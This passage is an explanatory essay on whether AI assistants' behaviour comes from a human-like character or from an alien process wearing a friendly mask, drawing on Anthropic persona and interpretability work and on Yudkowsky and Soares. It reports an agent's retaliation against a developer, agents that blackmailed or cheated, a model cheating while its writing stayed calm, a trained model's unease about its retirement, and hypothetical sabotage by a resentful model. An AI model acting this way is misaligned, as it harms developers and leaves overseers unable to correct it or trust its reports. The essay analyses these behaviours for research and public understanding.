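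It is unclear how far the agent acted on its own. Shambaugh first wrote that it had acted autonomously and that its owner was unknown, but he later linked to a follow-up titled "The Operator Came Forward". As he explains, people who run such agents give them an initial personality, so the owner could have made this one quarrelsome. The incident shows that an agent can produce something that works as retaliation, but it is still unclear how readily one would do so without encouragement.

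### A character or a mask

Marks and colleagues conclude that anthropomorphic reasoning about AI assistants is "productive". For example, if you know that the Assistant dislikes answering harmful requests, you can predict that it will also object to training that would make it answer them. They expect dangerous behaviour to come from traits people recognise, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. Resentment might arise if the model writes the Assistant as a being that deserves moral consideration and believes humans have mistreated it. Such a character might take revenge by sabotaging its developer's work. Training the Assistant to deny that it has any moral status could make this worse, because the model might infer that the Assistant is lying under pressure. They advise treating the Assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does. In 2001 Yudkowsky was arguing against people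 who gave much the same advice, but those people expected resentment in any enslaved mind, whereas Marks and colleagues expect it only because of what the model has read.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a similar view in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that models inherit a wide range of human-like motivations from their training text, and that later training mostly selects among these rather than giving the model one new goal. He did not find this reassuring in itself, since some humans are paranoid or violent and a powerful AI might acquire such a personality.

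In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accept that language models talk like people but deny that they are like people underneath. They argue that a model can predict what a person would say without being like one, just as a sober actor can play a drunk. Training rewards behaviour, and many different internal processes could produce the same behaviour. They compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food but produced humans who buy calorie-free sweeteners. A powerful AI, they argue, could likewise come to want things that nobody intended and that no human would want.

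People often illustrate this view with a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. Marks and colleagues contrast the monster with an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program and has no aims of its own. They don't settle which picture is more accurate, and they describe several possibilities in between. For example, training that rewards keeping users engaged might produce a simple mechanism that switches between characters until one holds the user's attention, even though none of the characters has that goal. Or the model might be generating a story in which a helpful assistant gradually becomes corrupt. The Assistant would not be planning this, so examining its present intentions would not reveal the danger.

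| | If the character explains the behaviour | If an alien process wears the character as a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Changes the character's traits, often in many situations at once | Improves the performance, while the underlying process may develop aims of its own |
| Unfamiliar situations | The AI does what such a character would do, and its failures look human | The AI may drop the character and pursue aims that no human has |

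Most of the evidence so far comes from situations in which the two readings make the same predictions. Under both, a model should sound human in ordinary use, and a good enough mask would also include convincing panic or anger. The emotion vectors are more useful for distinguishing the readings because they show that human-like concepts help cause the behaviour rather than merely describe it, although a process with strange aims could use these concepts too.

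Some other findings support the first reading. Marks and colleagues report that models keep most of their concepts from the first stage of training when they become assistants. In one study of emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, the internal feature that most strongly controlled the effect was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. Sofroniew and colleagues found that assistant training shifted Claude's emotional profile in much the same way across situations and largely preserved its structure. The training made gloomy and reflective emotions more active, and playful and spiteful ones less so. When asked about its possible retirement, the version from before this training replied that it would accept the decision, while the trained version wrote that there was "something unsettling about obsolescence".

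This evidence may be biased. Researchers can recognise a concept inherited from human writing much more easily than one that originated in the model, so they may find mostly human-like concepts. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this.

They also tested what the model does when it isn't playing the Assistant. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats as plain text, without the usual conversation format, it continued the text as though it were part of a computer file, adding several lines of technical data. An underlying process with its own plans might have done something more purposeful. The result is evidence against a process that pursues its aims in everything it writes, but not against one that does so only when its words have consequences.

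A second test is harder to reconcile with the idea of a neutral operating system. The researchers wrote a message in which a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin toss will decide its task, which is either a harmless problem about dice or helping to poison a city's water supply. The message stops just before the result, and the model has to continue in the *user's* voice. It wrote the result that led to the dice problem 88 per cent of the time and the other result 1 per cent of the time. The same bias appeared across 50 variations of the message, whereas the version trained only to predict text usually gave each side of the coin about half the probability. The Assistant isn't speaking here, so its preferences have somehow affected how the model writes the rest of the scene. Those preferences are hardly alien, since most people would also hope for the dice problem.

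The character reading, which treats a model's behaviour as that of a human-like character, may explain too much. Models have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and nonsensical strings of text can make them comply with requests they would normally refuse. Marks and colleagues attribute such lapses to the model's limits as an author, just as a novelist who gets the boiling point of water wrong will write a chemist who gets it wrong. This is reasonable for arithmetic mistakes, but if every inhuman act counts as a clumsy portrayal of a human-like character, no behaviour could count against the theory. A fairer test would be whether a model ever skilfully pursues something that no character in its training text would want. None of the cases described here clearly shows this, since the agents that blackmailed or cheated sought things that people in stories also want, such as survival or a passing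 grade.

That absence is reassuring about present models but much less so about later ones. Programs that learned chess and Go only by playing against themselves became superhuman at pursuing a goal without any human character to imitate, so training by reward can create goal-directed behaviour from scratch. Marks and colleagues expect much heavier training of this kind to give language models more opportunity to develop such behaviour. They also think human-like characters may be a poor fit for very unfamiliar work, such as interpreting industrial sensors or running hundreds of factories at once. But they had not found their account any less useful during 2025, when such training grew a great deal, though they did not measure this. Text about earlier AI assistants also keeps entering the training data, which gives each new model more information about the character it is meant to imitate.

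In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a more recent report from Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) writes that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Jack Lindsey also co-authored the persona paper, and this finding is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of its account. If training examples are evidence about a single character, training in honesty should affect behaviour as widely as training on insecure code did. The model may instead learn that the Assistant is honest in the kind of conversation it was trained on, as some people are scrupulous at work but unreliable at home. Yudkowsky and Soares would also expect narrow effects, because they think training improves the model's act in the situations it covers. The finding weakens the case for relying on a good character in new situations, but it isn't evidence of a hidden alien goal.

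Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers can therefore learn less from what the character says about its motives. This was already an unreliable guide, since a model made more desperate by researchers cheated while its writing stayed calm. Character training does sometimes affect behavior it didn't cover, as when Anthropic's stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail without mentioning it. Until researchers can predict which lessons will carry over, they have to test a model's character separately in each new kind of situation.
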